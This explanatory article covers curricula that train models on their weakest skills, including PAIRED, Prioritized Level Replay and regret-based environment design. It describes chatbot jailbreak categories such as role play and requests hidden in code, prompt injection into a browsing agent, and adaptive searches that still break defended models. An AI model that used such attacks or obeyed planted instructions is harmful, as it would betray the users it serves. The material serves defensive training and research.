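# Training on a model's weakest skills, and the threats such curricula leave uncovered

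## How a weakness-driven curriculum works, and what coverage means

A weakness-driven curriculum trains a machine-learning system more on the tasks or attacks where it currently does worst or has the most to learn. Researchers use such curricula to train simulated robots and maze-solving agents, to teach language models mathematics, and to make chatbots harder to trick into giving harmful answers. This saves training time, because practice on what a model already does well changes it little.

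Designers decide in advance what can count as a weakness, either by writing a taxonomy (a fixed list or grid of threat categories) or by building a program that generates tasks. If the taxonomy omits a weakness, or the program cannot generate tasks that test it, the weakness is not measured and the model gets no extra practice on it. Training on the covered weaknesses might still help with the others, but only testing can show whether it does. This matters most in security, where an attacker can choose whatever the defender left out.

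### Agents, levels and attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent takes actions in an environment, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. In a maze, for example, the reward might be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. Training adjusts how the agent chooses actions so that its expected return goes up.

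A level is one concrete training environment, such as a single maze with its walls and goal in particular places. A generator is a program that produces levels, and the level space is every level it can produce. The simplest way to use a generator is domain randomisation, which means drawing levels at random, regardless of how the agent performs. This is the baseline a curriculum has to beat. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, grants that it is often a strong baseline, but says it can disappoint because the mix of levels depends on quirks of the generator and because the levels most useful for learning may appear rarely or never.

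Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods that automatically choose or generate levels based on the agent's performance. The methods score levels differently. Some use regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return. Others use learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Jiang treats domain randomisation as the special case of UED in which every level gets the same score.

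For a language model, the counterpart of a hard level is an attack, an input designed to draw an unsafe response. Typically, this might be a request for help with a crime, presented as a scene in a play. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw an unsafe response. It depends on who judges what is unsafe, and the judge is usually another model. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for generating attacks automatically, compared two such judges with people on 100 responses. The models agreed with the people 81% and 78% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 83% of the time. Model judges are therefore accurate enough to use, but a gap of a few points between two attack success rates may come from the judge.

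### The loop

A basic weakness-driven curriculum runs as follows:

1. Divide the threats or tasks into categories.
2. Measure how often the model fails in each category.
3. Sample training examples in proportion to those failure rates.
4. Train on the sample.
5. Measure again, and go back to step 3.

If the model fails at rate fᵢ in category i, and the training set has room for N examples, category i gets N × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₘ) of them.

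In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this rule to teach mathematics to language models. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 12,000 problems in categories such as algebra and geometry. A problem counted as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reached 50% in any pass through the data and was trending downwards. Another language model then recombined the concepts behind the failed problems, within each category, into new problems. The researchers used the failure rates to divide 40,000 new problems among the categories. After a second round of training that included the new problems, the model averaged 56.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks. The same model, trained for as many steps on the original problems alone, averaged 46.7%.

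Some of that ten-point gain may come from the fresh problems rather than the targeting, because the comparison model saw no new material. In a second experiment that separates the two effects, Liang and colleagues added 40,000 problems from an existing collection, choosing either those most like the model's failures or a random set. The targeted problems gave better results. The model quickly mastered the random ones and then learned nothing more from them. This is the study's closest comparison with domain randomisation. All the benchmarks were in mathematics, though, so the result is limited to the subject that the categories already covered.

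The study also shows why training on a model's weakest skills seldom means training on problems it always fails. The training algorithm that Liang and colleagues used produces no update from a problem if every attempt at it earns the same reward, so they kept only new problems of middling difficulty, for example those the model solved in 25% to 75% of its tries.

Companies also run the loop on products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects a web browser in which a language model clicks and types for the user. Prompt injection means planting instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI trained a second model to search for injections that work, and then trained the browser model against them, "prioritizing the attacks where the target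 agents currently fail". The account mentions no fixed list of attack categories. Coverage is limited instead by what the attacking model can come up with, and OpenAI calls the surface open to attack "effectively unbounded". OpenAI reports that the search found strategies its human testers had not found, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the training.

### Five categories, four of them named

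In an example with invented numbers, a developer sorts attacks on a chatbot into four categories, measures the attack success rate in each, and has room for 1,000 training prompts. The categories leave out a fifth kind of attack, which hides the harmful request inside computer code.

| Category | Success rate before | Training prompts | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 40% | 500 | 8% |
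| Misspellings | 20% | 250 | 4% |
| Appeals to authority | 10% | 125 | 4% |
| Emotional pressure | 10% | 125 | 4% |
| **Average of the named four** | **20%** | | **5%** |
| Requests hidden in code (unnamed) | 60% | 0 | 20%, 60% or 75% |

The developer correctly reports that the average attack success rate fell from 20% to 5% across the four categories it measured. Across all five categories, weighted equally, the average was 28% before training. Afterwards it is 8% if attacks hidden in code became much less effective, 16% if they stayed as effective, and 19% if they became more effective. The developer never measured these attacks, so its report would be the same in all three cases.

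Running the loop again does not help the fifth category, because targeting changes the weights of the categories on the list but does not add new ones. With the new failure rates, the named categories get 400, 200, 200 and 200 prompts, and the fifth again gets none. Random sampling over the same list would give each named category 250 prompts and the fifth none. If the developer had put the fifth category on the list at the start, it would have received the largest share, about 429 of the 1,000 prompts.

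Real averages can hide this kind of collapse. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, on pictures where waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds against land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers added a strong penalty to keep the network from memorising its training pictures, average accuracy fell to 95.7% and accuracy on the worst combination fell to 21.3%. Both versions were trained for good average performance, without a curriculum. The researchers could see the drop because they had labelled the backgrounds.

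### A general skill, or the list

Training on weak points might make attacks hidden in code less effective, even if no training prompt resembled them. One hypothesis is that this practice teaches a general skill, since failures in different categories can share a cause. Perhaps the chatbot falls for role play and for misspellings because it reacts to the wording of a request and neglects its purpose. Heavy practice on those failures would then push it towards judging the purpose, which is the same whether a harmful request is written as code or as role play. Weak points would be useful to train on because the shortcuts that work on easy cases fail there. Jiang similarly argues that if all levels share the same underlying rules, experience in individual levels can reveal those rules, and reports that agents trained with UED did better on levels they had never seen.

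The rival hypothesis is that practice teaches the model to handle only the attacks on the list. A chatbot can bring down every measured rate by learning to refuse whenever a user proposes a role or misspells a dangerous word. Those cues don't help against code. They could even do harm if the model comes to treat any prompt without them as safe, which is one way the fifth category could go from 60% to 75%. There is evidence for this hypothesis too. Jiang's thesis starts from the observation that agents "easily overfit" to their simulated training environments, meaning that they master those environments without learning anything that carries over. Sagawa and colleagues found overfitting even within the named groups. On three datasets, their ordinarily trained models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in even the worst group, but accuracy on new examples in the worst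 group was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

Both hypotheses can be partly right. Training might teach a skill that carries over to new wordings but not to new kinds of attack. Theory alone will not settle how broadly the skill generalizes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that it is easy to construct families of environments in which success on the training levels doesn't help on new ones. Any guarantee of generalization needs a further assumption about what the training and test levels have in common.

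### What follows from good scores on the list

One modest guarantee holds whichever hypothesis is right. Each response gets a loss between 0 and some maximum B. For attacks, the loss is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, so B is 1 and the average loss is the attack success rate. Let L(P) be the model's average loss on inputs drawn from a distribution P, and let P₁ to Pₘ be the input distributions of the named categories.

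Suppose the loss is at most e on every named category. A mixture Q draws from category i with probability qᵢ, and the average loss on it is the weighted average of the separate losses:

L(Q) = q₁L(P₁) + … + qₘL(Pₘ) ≤ e

An attacker who only blends the named categories, in any proportions, therefore does no better than one who uses the single worst category. Sagawa and colleagues used this fact in group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst of a set of predefined groups. The method is closely related to the curriculum loop; *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as a search over weighted combinations of the groups that emphasises those with higher loss. Aiming at the weakest group can work very well when the groups have been named. With the strong penalty,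 the method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 21.3% to 84.6%.

Now take a new distribution T that is not a mixture of the named categories. Its total variation distance from Q, written TV(T, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that T and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The difference in average loss is a sum over inputs x:

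L(T) − L(Q) = Σ (T(x) − Q(x)) × loss(x)

Inputs that are rarer under T than under Q can only lower this sum, so dropping them gives an upper limit. On the remaining inputs the loss is at most B, and the extra probability that T gives them adds up to exactly TV(T, Q). Hence:

L(T) ≤ e + B × TV(T, Q)

In the invented example, the worst named category ends at 8%, so e is 0.08 and any blend of the four named categories succeeds at most 8% of the time. If one attack in ten hides its request in code, and such prompts never occur in the named categories, the distance is 0.1 and the limit rises to 18%. If every attack hides its request in code, the distance is 1 and the limit is 108%, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The true rate might be 20%, but good scores on the named categories alone cannot establish a limit below 100% for inputs that do not overlap with them.

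Theorems like this are standard in the study of how models perform on new data. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017), for example, proves one using a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence. Similar inputs are sometimes not enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds a term for cases where no single classifier does well on both the training data and the new data, which can happen when the same input calls for different answers.

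The bound requires e to be measured on new examples of each category, because the loss on the training examples can be close to zero while the loss on new ones is large, as it was with the birds. It also requires the inputs within each category to keep the same distribution. A determined attacker will change that distribution. Someone who searches for the role-play prompts that still work will find rare ones, and these can be very different from the role-play prompts in the test even though any reader would put them in the same category.

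### What "coverage" measures

Developers often support safety claims with a coverage figure, the share of a set of threats that training or testing has reached. The figure means little unless they specify the set. The developer in the example covered 100% of the named categories, 80% of the five categories, and an unknown share of all possible attacks.

Samvelyan and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of non-empty cells in a grid, where each cell stands for one combination of named features. When they applied their method to trivia questions that a model gets wrong, it covered 97% of the grid, against 90% for a simpler method. A cell counts as filled even if the model answered its question correctly. The features are "pre-defined and fixed", so the 97% includes only combinations of features that the designers chose.

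*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the variety of distinct failures that a search finds. Training against failures found by plain repeated sampling reduced the starting model's attack success rate from 75% to 36%. The paper attributes a further improvement to the broader coverage of its own, more varied sampling. Coverage in this sense can include failures that nobody had named. The drawback is that the total number of kinds of failure is unknown, so if a search finds fifty, nobody can work out whether that is most of them.

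For agents, the natural space is the level space. In Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, the standard procedure trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels that the generator can make.

### Four tests of generalisation

The bound guarantees nothing beyond the list, so only experiments can show whether a gain extends further. These experiments differ widely in how far their tests are from the training material, and the table orders them from the weakest test to the strongest.

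| Test | Attacks on a language model | Levels for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of a named category | Unseen prompts of a kind used in training | New levels from the same generator |
| A fresh adaptive search within named categories | A new search for prompts that beat the trained model | No standard counterpart |
| A new attack method | A technique that played no part in training | New arrangements of known features |
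| An unnamed category | A kind of threat missing from the taxonomy | Features that the generator cannot make |

An adaptive attack is one that somebody searches for, or trains, against the already defended model. Testing with adaptive attacks can give very different results from testing on new examples. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model, to refuse attacks that their search had found. Similar attacks held out of the training succeeded 92% of the time before it and 0.3% afterwards. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, with the same grid of categories, the attack success rate reached 39%. The held-out prompts came from a search against the old version, and the model had learned to resist prompts like them, while the new search could find weaknesses that remained after training.

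Many published figures come from attacks that the testers prepared on one model and then reused on another, so it is worth checking whether an attack was adapted to the model being tested. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the two kinds separately, with one attack transferred unchanged and others re-optimised against each defended model. It also notes that its random search ran only once per harmful request, so a larger search budget could raise the success rates. Because the strength of an adaptive test depends on the effort put into it, the order in the table is only rough. A new method that the tester applies with a few ready-made prompts may be easier to resist than a long search within a familiar category.

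With levels, the boundary between new arrangements and new features depends on the generator. Jiang's maze tests include mazes that are larger than any in training or have denser obstacles. These lie outside the training level space, but they consist of the same walls and corridors, and Jiang expects transfer to remain possible where the agent's observations and the rules of the environment stay the same. If the generator can place only walls, however, the agent would never meet a locked door in training, whichever mazes the curriculum chose.

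## PAIRED: training on the mazes an agent handles worst

One way to find an agent's weak points is to reward a second program, an adversary, for building levels on which the agent scores badly. When the levels are mazes, the adversary soon learns to wall off the goal, because the agent then scores zero, the lowest possible score, whatever it does. The agent learns nothing from these mazes because every attempt earns the same score.

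Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call this approach minimax training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, the paper that named UED. They saw the same failure in a simulated one-legged robot, whose reward fell to zero and stayed there once the adversary could push its joints at full strength. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured this failure by keeping a store of the mazes on which an agent scored lowest and training the agent on them. In most of their runs, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with 7% to 18% of mazes drawn at random. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes.

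### Regret instead of reward

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's return. Regret is zero in a sealed maze, where both returns are zero, and in a maze that the agent already solves as fast as possible. The adversary therefore gets a reward only for solvable mazes that the agent solves badly or not at all.

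Among the mazes an agent fails, regret is also higher on easy ones than on hard ones. In these experiments, an agent that reaches the goal after M steps, with a limit of T steps, receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T. If the limit is 250 steps, the maximum reward is 0.96 for a maze with a 10-step solution and 0.64 for one with a 100-step solution. An agent that fails both has more regret on the shorter one, so the adversary builds short mazes first. Once the agent has mastered those, only longer mazes still produce regret, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting a schedule.

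Decision theorists have long studied how to act when nobody knows the probabilities of the possible situations. Domain randomisation treats all situations as equally likely, while minimax training maximises the lowest score. A third rule, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, minimises the largest regret. Dennis and colleagues compare the rules using made-up payoffs, where 75 or more is a success and 0 or less is a failure. Suppose one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the solvable level and −1 on the impossible one. Minimax training selects the first policy, which is useless, because 0 is better than −1. Minimising the largest regret selects the second, because its largest regret is 1, on the impossible level, while the first policy's is 100, on the solvable level.

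A high average score can also hide failure on a level that can be solved. Suppose one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while each of its rivals scores 0 on one level and 100 on the other four. Each rival has a higher average, 80, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the first policy.

### How PAIRED works

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to improve, the antagonist is a second agent whose scores serve as a benchmark, and the generator builds the mazes. Each round runs as follows:

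1. The generator builds a maze on a grid with 13 × 13 free tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, and then has 50 turns to place walls. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times. They see only a 5 × 5 patch of it at any moment.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
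4. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for higher regret, and the protagonist for lower regret.

If the antagonist's best run earns 0.9 and the protagonist's runs average 0.2, the generator earns the difference, 0.7. If neither agent can reach the goal, it earns 0. That is correct when the goal is walled off, but solvable mazes that defeat both agents also earn 0 and shouldn't. The reward therefore doesn't measure a weakness that the two agents share, even though the generator can build mazes that would expose it.

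The argument that this process produces a useful policy assumes that the three programs reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own behaviour. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist could not do better by changing together. Under these assumptions, the pair has found the maze, and the way of playing it, that beats the protagonist by the widest margin, so the margin equals the protagonist's largest true regret. The protagonist cannot make that margin smaller, so it has a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret is as small as any policy can achieve.

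PAIRED's proof assumes that the generator and antagonist cannot do better by changing strategy together. Without this assumption, the players could be in an equilibrium where the generator builds only sealed mazes and neither agent can solve any maze, which leaves the protagonist useless. No player gains by changing alone. If the generator switches to solvable mazes, both agents still fail them, and if the antagonist learns to navigate, it has no solvable maze to use this on. The generator and antagonist would gain by changing together, so the assumption rules this equilibrium out. Without it, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. They also tried two versions of PAIRED with no fixed antagonist, which makes teamwork impossible. Both still beat the older methods on difficult mazes, but did worse than the original.

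### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, minimax training, and a version of minimax training with several adversaries and agents. They trained each method five times from different random starting points. Only PAIRED produced mazes whose solutions kept getting longer during training, and only its agents learned to solve them.

They then tested the agents on mazes that played no part in training. On simple ones, which differed mainly in the number of walls, most methods did well. The gap opened on larger designs that people had drawn to be difficult:

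| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax training | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five agents, so 18% is nine successes. The researchers also chose PAIRED's settings partly by its results on another labyrinth and another maze, so the test is somewhat less independent than it looks. Still, domain randomisation never solved either design, and random placement almost never produces long corridors. Like Jiang's larger mazes, these designs are new arrangements of known features.

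PAIRED performed worse when other researchers retrained it. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained it with at most 25 walls per maze and tested it on twelve mazes, of which it solved 24% on average. Robust PLR, a method that replays the randomly generated mazes with the highest estimated regret, solved 64%. Mediratta and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind early and never recovered. After 5 million steps, it still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. Rewarding the programs for varied behaviour and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist raised the maze result to 59%. These results are consistent with the equilibrium argument, which applies only to training that reaches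 an equilibrium.

### What the guarantee covers

Let Θ be the level space, and write Regret(π, θ) for the regret of a policy π on a level θ. The smallest possible worst-case regret is

R* = min over all policies π of [ max over all θ in Θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

and a minimax regret policy π* satisfies

Regret(π*, θ) ≤ R* for every θ in Θ.

The bound applies to every level in Θ, including levels that training never visited. It limits how far a policy's return can fall below the best achievable return, so a policy can meet it and still have a low success rate if R* is large. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions under which training produces a policy that meets the bound. The environment must be finite, so that an equilibrium exists, and training must reach that equilibrium, which nothing guarantees. The regret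 must also be exact or, in PAIRED's case, the antagonist must play as well as possible.

Under further conditions, the bound guarantees that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues assume that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. A minimax regret policy's worst-case regret can be no higher, so it can't fail a solvable level, because failing one would mean regret at least as large as the gap. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still gives this guarantee, which holds at equilibrium, as a reason to train on regret.

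The maze reward does not meet the second condition. A failure earns 0, a very slow success 0.1 and a fast one almost 1, so rewards for success vary by almost 0.9, while the gap between a failure and a very slow success is only 0.1. The evidence that PAIRED works in mazes is therefore experimental, since the theorem does not guarantee it even with perfect training.

"Every solvable level" also means every solvable level in Θ. With the generator that can place only walls, no level in Θ contains a door. If a minimax regret policy is changed so that the agent stands still whenever it sees a locked door, its regret on every level in Θ stays the same. The changed policy is still a minimax regret policy, but it fails completely on a maze with a door, so the guarantee cannot limit regret on mazes with doors.

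Letting the generator build a wider range of mazes can make training worse. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that went through the grid tile by tile and could fill any number of tiles. Its agents learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for agents trained with the generator limited to 50 walls. The researchers suspect that the freer generator began by producing mostly impossible mazes, which gave neither the agents nor the generator anything to learn from.

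### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Beukman and colleagues describe how training can also miss a weakness on levels inside the level space when an agent cannot see everything it needs to know.

An invented example has two kinds of maze, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in either. In a fork, the goal is on the left or the right, but the agent can't see which and gets only one try. If it goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the goal is on the left and q when it is on the right. The larger value is always at least 0.5, so the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing each side half the time. In an open maze, the agent can see the goal. It currently reaches the goal 70% of the time and could learn to reach it every time.

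| Kind of maze | Regret now | Lowest possible regret | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Open mazes | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

An adversary that maximises regret picks only forks, where there is nothing left to learn. The agent never practises on open mazes, so its success rate there stays at 70%. The guarantee still holds, because R* is 0.5 and no regret exceeds it. The success rate on open mazes could fall to 50% before the adversary would return to them. Scoring levels by learnability, p(1−p), would also favour the forks here, which score 0.25 compared with 0.21 for the open mazes.

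Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Their remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), plays the game several times over shrinking sets of levels:

1. Train against a regret-maximising adversary until the largest regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels this adversary used.
3. Start a new adversary that may use only the remaining levels, and train the agent only in situations that it can tell apart from the earlier ones.
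4. Repeat until no levels remain, or for a set number of rounds.

In the example, the agent first learns to guess evenly at forks. The next adversary can choose only open mazes, where regret can fall from 0.3 to 0. Beukman and colleagues prove that if each round reaches equilibrium, the largest regret over all levels stays at its minimum, and the largest regret over the remaining levels can fall but not rise.

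The experiments compare ReMiDi with a version of Robust PLR that uses exact regret scores. In one experiment, the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers. It can see which lever is correct on some levels but has to guess on others, where the stakes are ten times higher. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. Both methods' agents guessed correctly about once in 64 tries, as expected by chance, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent was always right and Robust PLR's failed. When the level space mixed ordinary mazes with forks, Robust PLR again trained almost only on forks and did worse than ReMiDi on standard test mazes. On four simulated robots, ReMiDi's average reward ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for Robust PLR.

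Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to contain regret that no agent can remove, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that practical methods estimate regret imperfectly, which keeps them from repeatedly choosing levels where the regret can't be removed. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which is often hard to work out outside a small simulation. Because it only redistributes training within Θ, it would not help with the locked door.

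### A weakness that nobody labelled

An agent can also have a weakness its designers have not thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied one such case, in which a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still navigates skilfully, but to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and call "go to the corner" a proxy goal.

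The two goals can be told apart only on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels. Let α be their share of the training levels, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that runs to the corner loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops a little short of the best average return, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the corner-running mouse is good enough to be the final result of domain randomisation, though the theorem doesn't show that training will produce it.

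An adversary that maximises regret does not have to keep to the share α. The corner-running mouse has high regret whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary can fill the training with those levels without being told the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of minimax regret comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels in the level space. This holds because the mouse in their setting sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal on every level. The minimax regret R* is then 0, and the policy's regret is at most ε on each of them.

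This result assumes that training can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct. If the agent sees only part of the level, the limit grows by the worst-case unavoidable regret minus the unavoidable regret on the levels where the agent will be used. For an agent trained on forks and open mazes but used only on open mazes, that difference is 0.5.

The researchers used three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner task. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so it made sense to collect them all, but they were plentiful in the distinguishing levels, where collecting them all wasted time. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing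 levels.

They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and with ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to the levels it replays. They ran each regret method with two estimates of the best achievable return. One was the highest return the agent had ever got on the level, and the other was the exact value, which they computed by solving the level.

| Method | Estimate of the best return | Result on distinguishing levels |
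|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | Followed the proxy until α reached about 10% (corner, keys) or 1% (dish) |
| Robust PLR | Highest so far | Correct at 1% in the corner task; least robust regret method overall |
| ACCEL | Highest so far | Correct at 1% in the corner task; worse than domain randomisation with keys |
| ACCEL | Exact | Correct in all three tasks at every α above zero |

The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish. The regret methods did better because they found the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they would have come up by chance. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were rarest, domain randomisation with 1,500 million training steps still did not match most of the regret methods with 200 million.

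The dish result depends partly on the agent's inputs. To provoke the failure, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

The failures with keys came from underestimating regret. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its highest return so far was well below what was possible. This made the distinguishing levels appear to have little regret, and the adversary did not select them. These errors affected ACCEL more than Robust PLR. Even where average scores were good, some agents did badly at certain cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 of them in one maze.

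All these successes needed at least a few distinguishing levels in training. When α was zero and ACCEL's changes could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, agents trained with every method followed the proxy goal, because the adversary had no level on which the mistake would lower the agent's reward. When the researchers let the changes move the cheese as well, ACCEL could produce levels that exposed the weakness, and it prevented the failure even at α = 0 without anyone having to label that weakness.

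Another experiment partly tests whether what agents learn in practice carries over to levels that training cannot reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese to a square around the corner during training, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly at every square size. The regret methods learned to look for the cheese in some of these settings but not all.

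## Prioritized Level Replay: how weakness is scored

PAIRED has to train a level generator and a second agent alongside the main agent, and the results suffer if either learns badly. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced a method, PLR, that needs neither. PLR draws levels at random, scores each by how much the agent still seems to have left to learn on it, and returns most often to the levels with the highest scores. The simulator only has to be able to rebuild a level from an identifier, such as the random seed that produced it. PLR treats high-scoring levels as the agent's weaknesses, so how well it works depends on how accurately the score measures what the agent has left to learn.

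### The algorithm

For every level the agent has played, PLR keeps the latest score and the number of the episode (one run through a level) in which the agent last played it. Each episode runs as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to replay an old level. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of the set that the agent has already played, so replays become more common until every episode is one.
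2. For a new level, pick one of the unplayed levels at random. For a replay, pick from the replay distribution described below.
3. Let the agent play the level, and train it on the result.
4. Record the level's new score and the episode number.

The score comes from the agent's own prediction errors. Besides choosing actions, the agent learns a value function V, which estimates the return it will get from its current situation onwards. After each step, the temporal-difference error compares the old estimate with what has happened since:

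δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and rₜ is the reward. If the agent expected a return of 0.3, received nothing, and then caught sight of the goal and expected 0.8, the error is about +0.5. For each step, PLR adds up the errors from there to the end of the episode, counting later ones for less. It then averages the sizes of these sums, ignoring their signs:

score = (1/T) × Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

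T is the length of the episode, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight on later errors shrinks. The result is roughly the average gap between the return the agent predicted and the return it got.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this gap is widest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where its results are still changing. The agent learns to predict failure on levels that are far too hard and success on levels it has mastered, so its predictions there are more accurate. They tested the idea on grid worlds whose levels are graded by difficulty. PLR had no access to the grades, but its replays moved from easier to harder levels as training went on.

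To turn scores into probabilities, PLR ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest and gives level i the probability

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

The temperature β controls how strongly the choice favours the top of the ranking, with smaller values favouring it more. A separate staleness distribution favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time. If c is the current episode and Cᵢ is the one in which the agent last played level i, then

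P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The replay distribution mixes the two, with a share ρ for staleness:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

The table works this out for three invented levels, with ρ = 0.1 and two temperatures.

| Level | Score | Rank | Episodes since last played | Chance of replay, β = 1 | Chance of replay, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 10 | 50.1% | 90.9% |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 30 | 27.5% | 3.1% |
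| C | 0.10 | 3 | 60 | 22.4% | 6.0% |

With β = 1, the ranks give weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so A's share of P_S is 54.5%. Its share of P_C is 10%, so its overall replay probability is 0.9 × 54.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 50.1%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the weights become 1, 1/1,024 and 1/59,049. Almost all of P_S then goes to A, and B and C are replayed almost entirely because of staleness. Jiang and colleagues got their best results on the Procgen games with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1.

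### Why staleness matters

PLR updates a level's score only when the agent plays that level. Suppose level C got its low score early in training, when the agent always failed there and correctly predicted that it would. The agent has since learned to open doors and could now make progress on C. C's score would rise if the agent played it again, but choosing by score alone, with β = 0.1, PLR would pick C about once in 59,000 replays. With the staleness term, it picks C about once in 17 replays, and the chance grows the longer C goes unplayed.

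PLR soon corrects scores that are too high, because it replays those levels and measures them again, but scores that are too low can persist for the rest of training. The basic curriculum loop avoids this by measuring every category in every round, which is practical with four categories but not with thousands of levels.

On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues found that replaying levels by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than choosing levels uniformly at random. Only a mixture of the two beat random choice, which means that targeting measured weaknesses can be worse than choosing at random if the measurements are out of date.

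### The Procgen experiment

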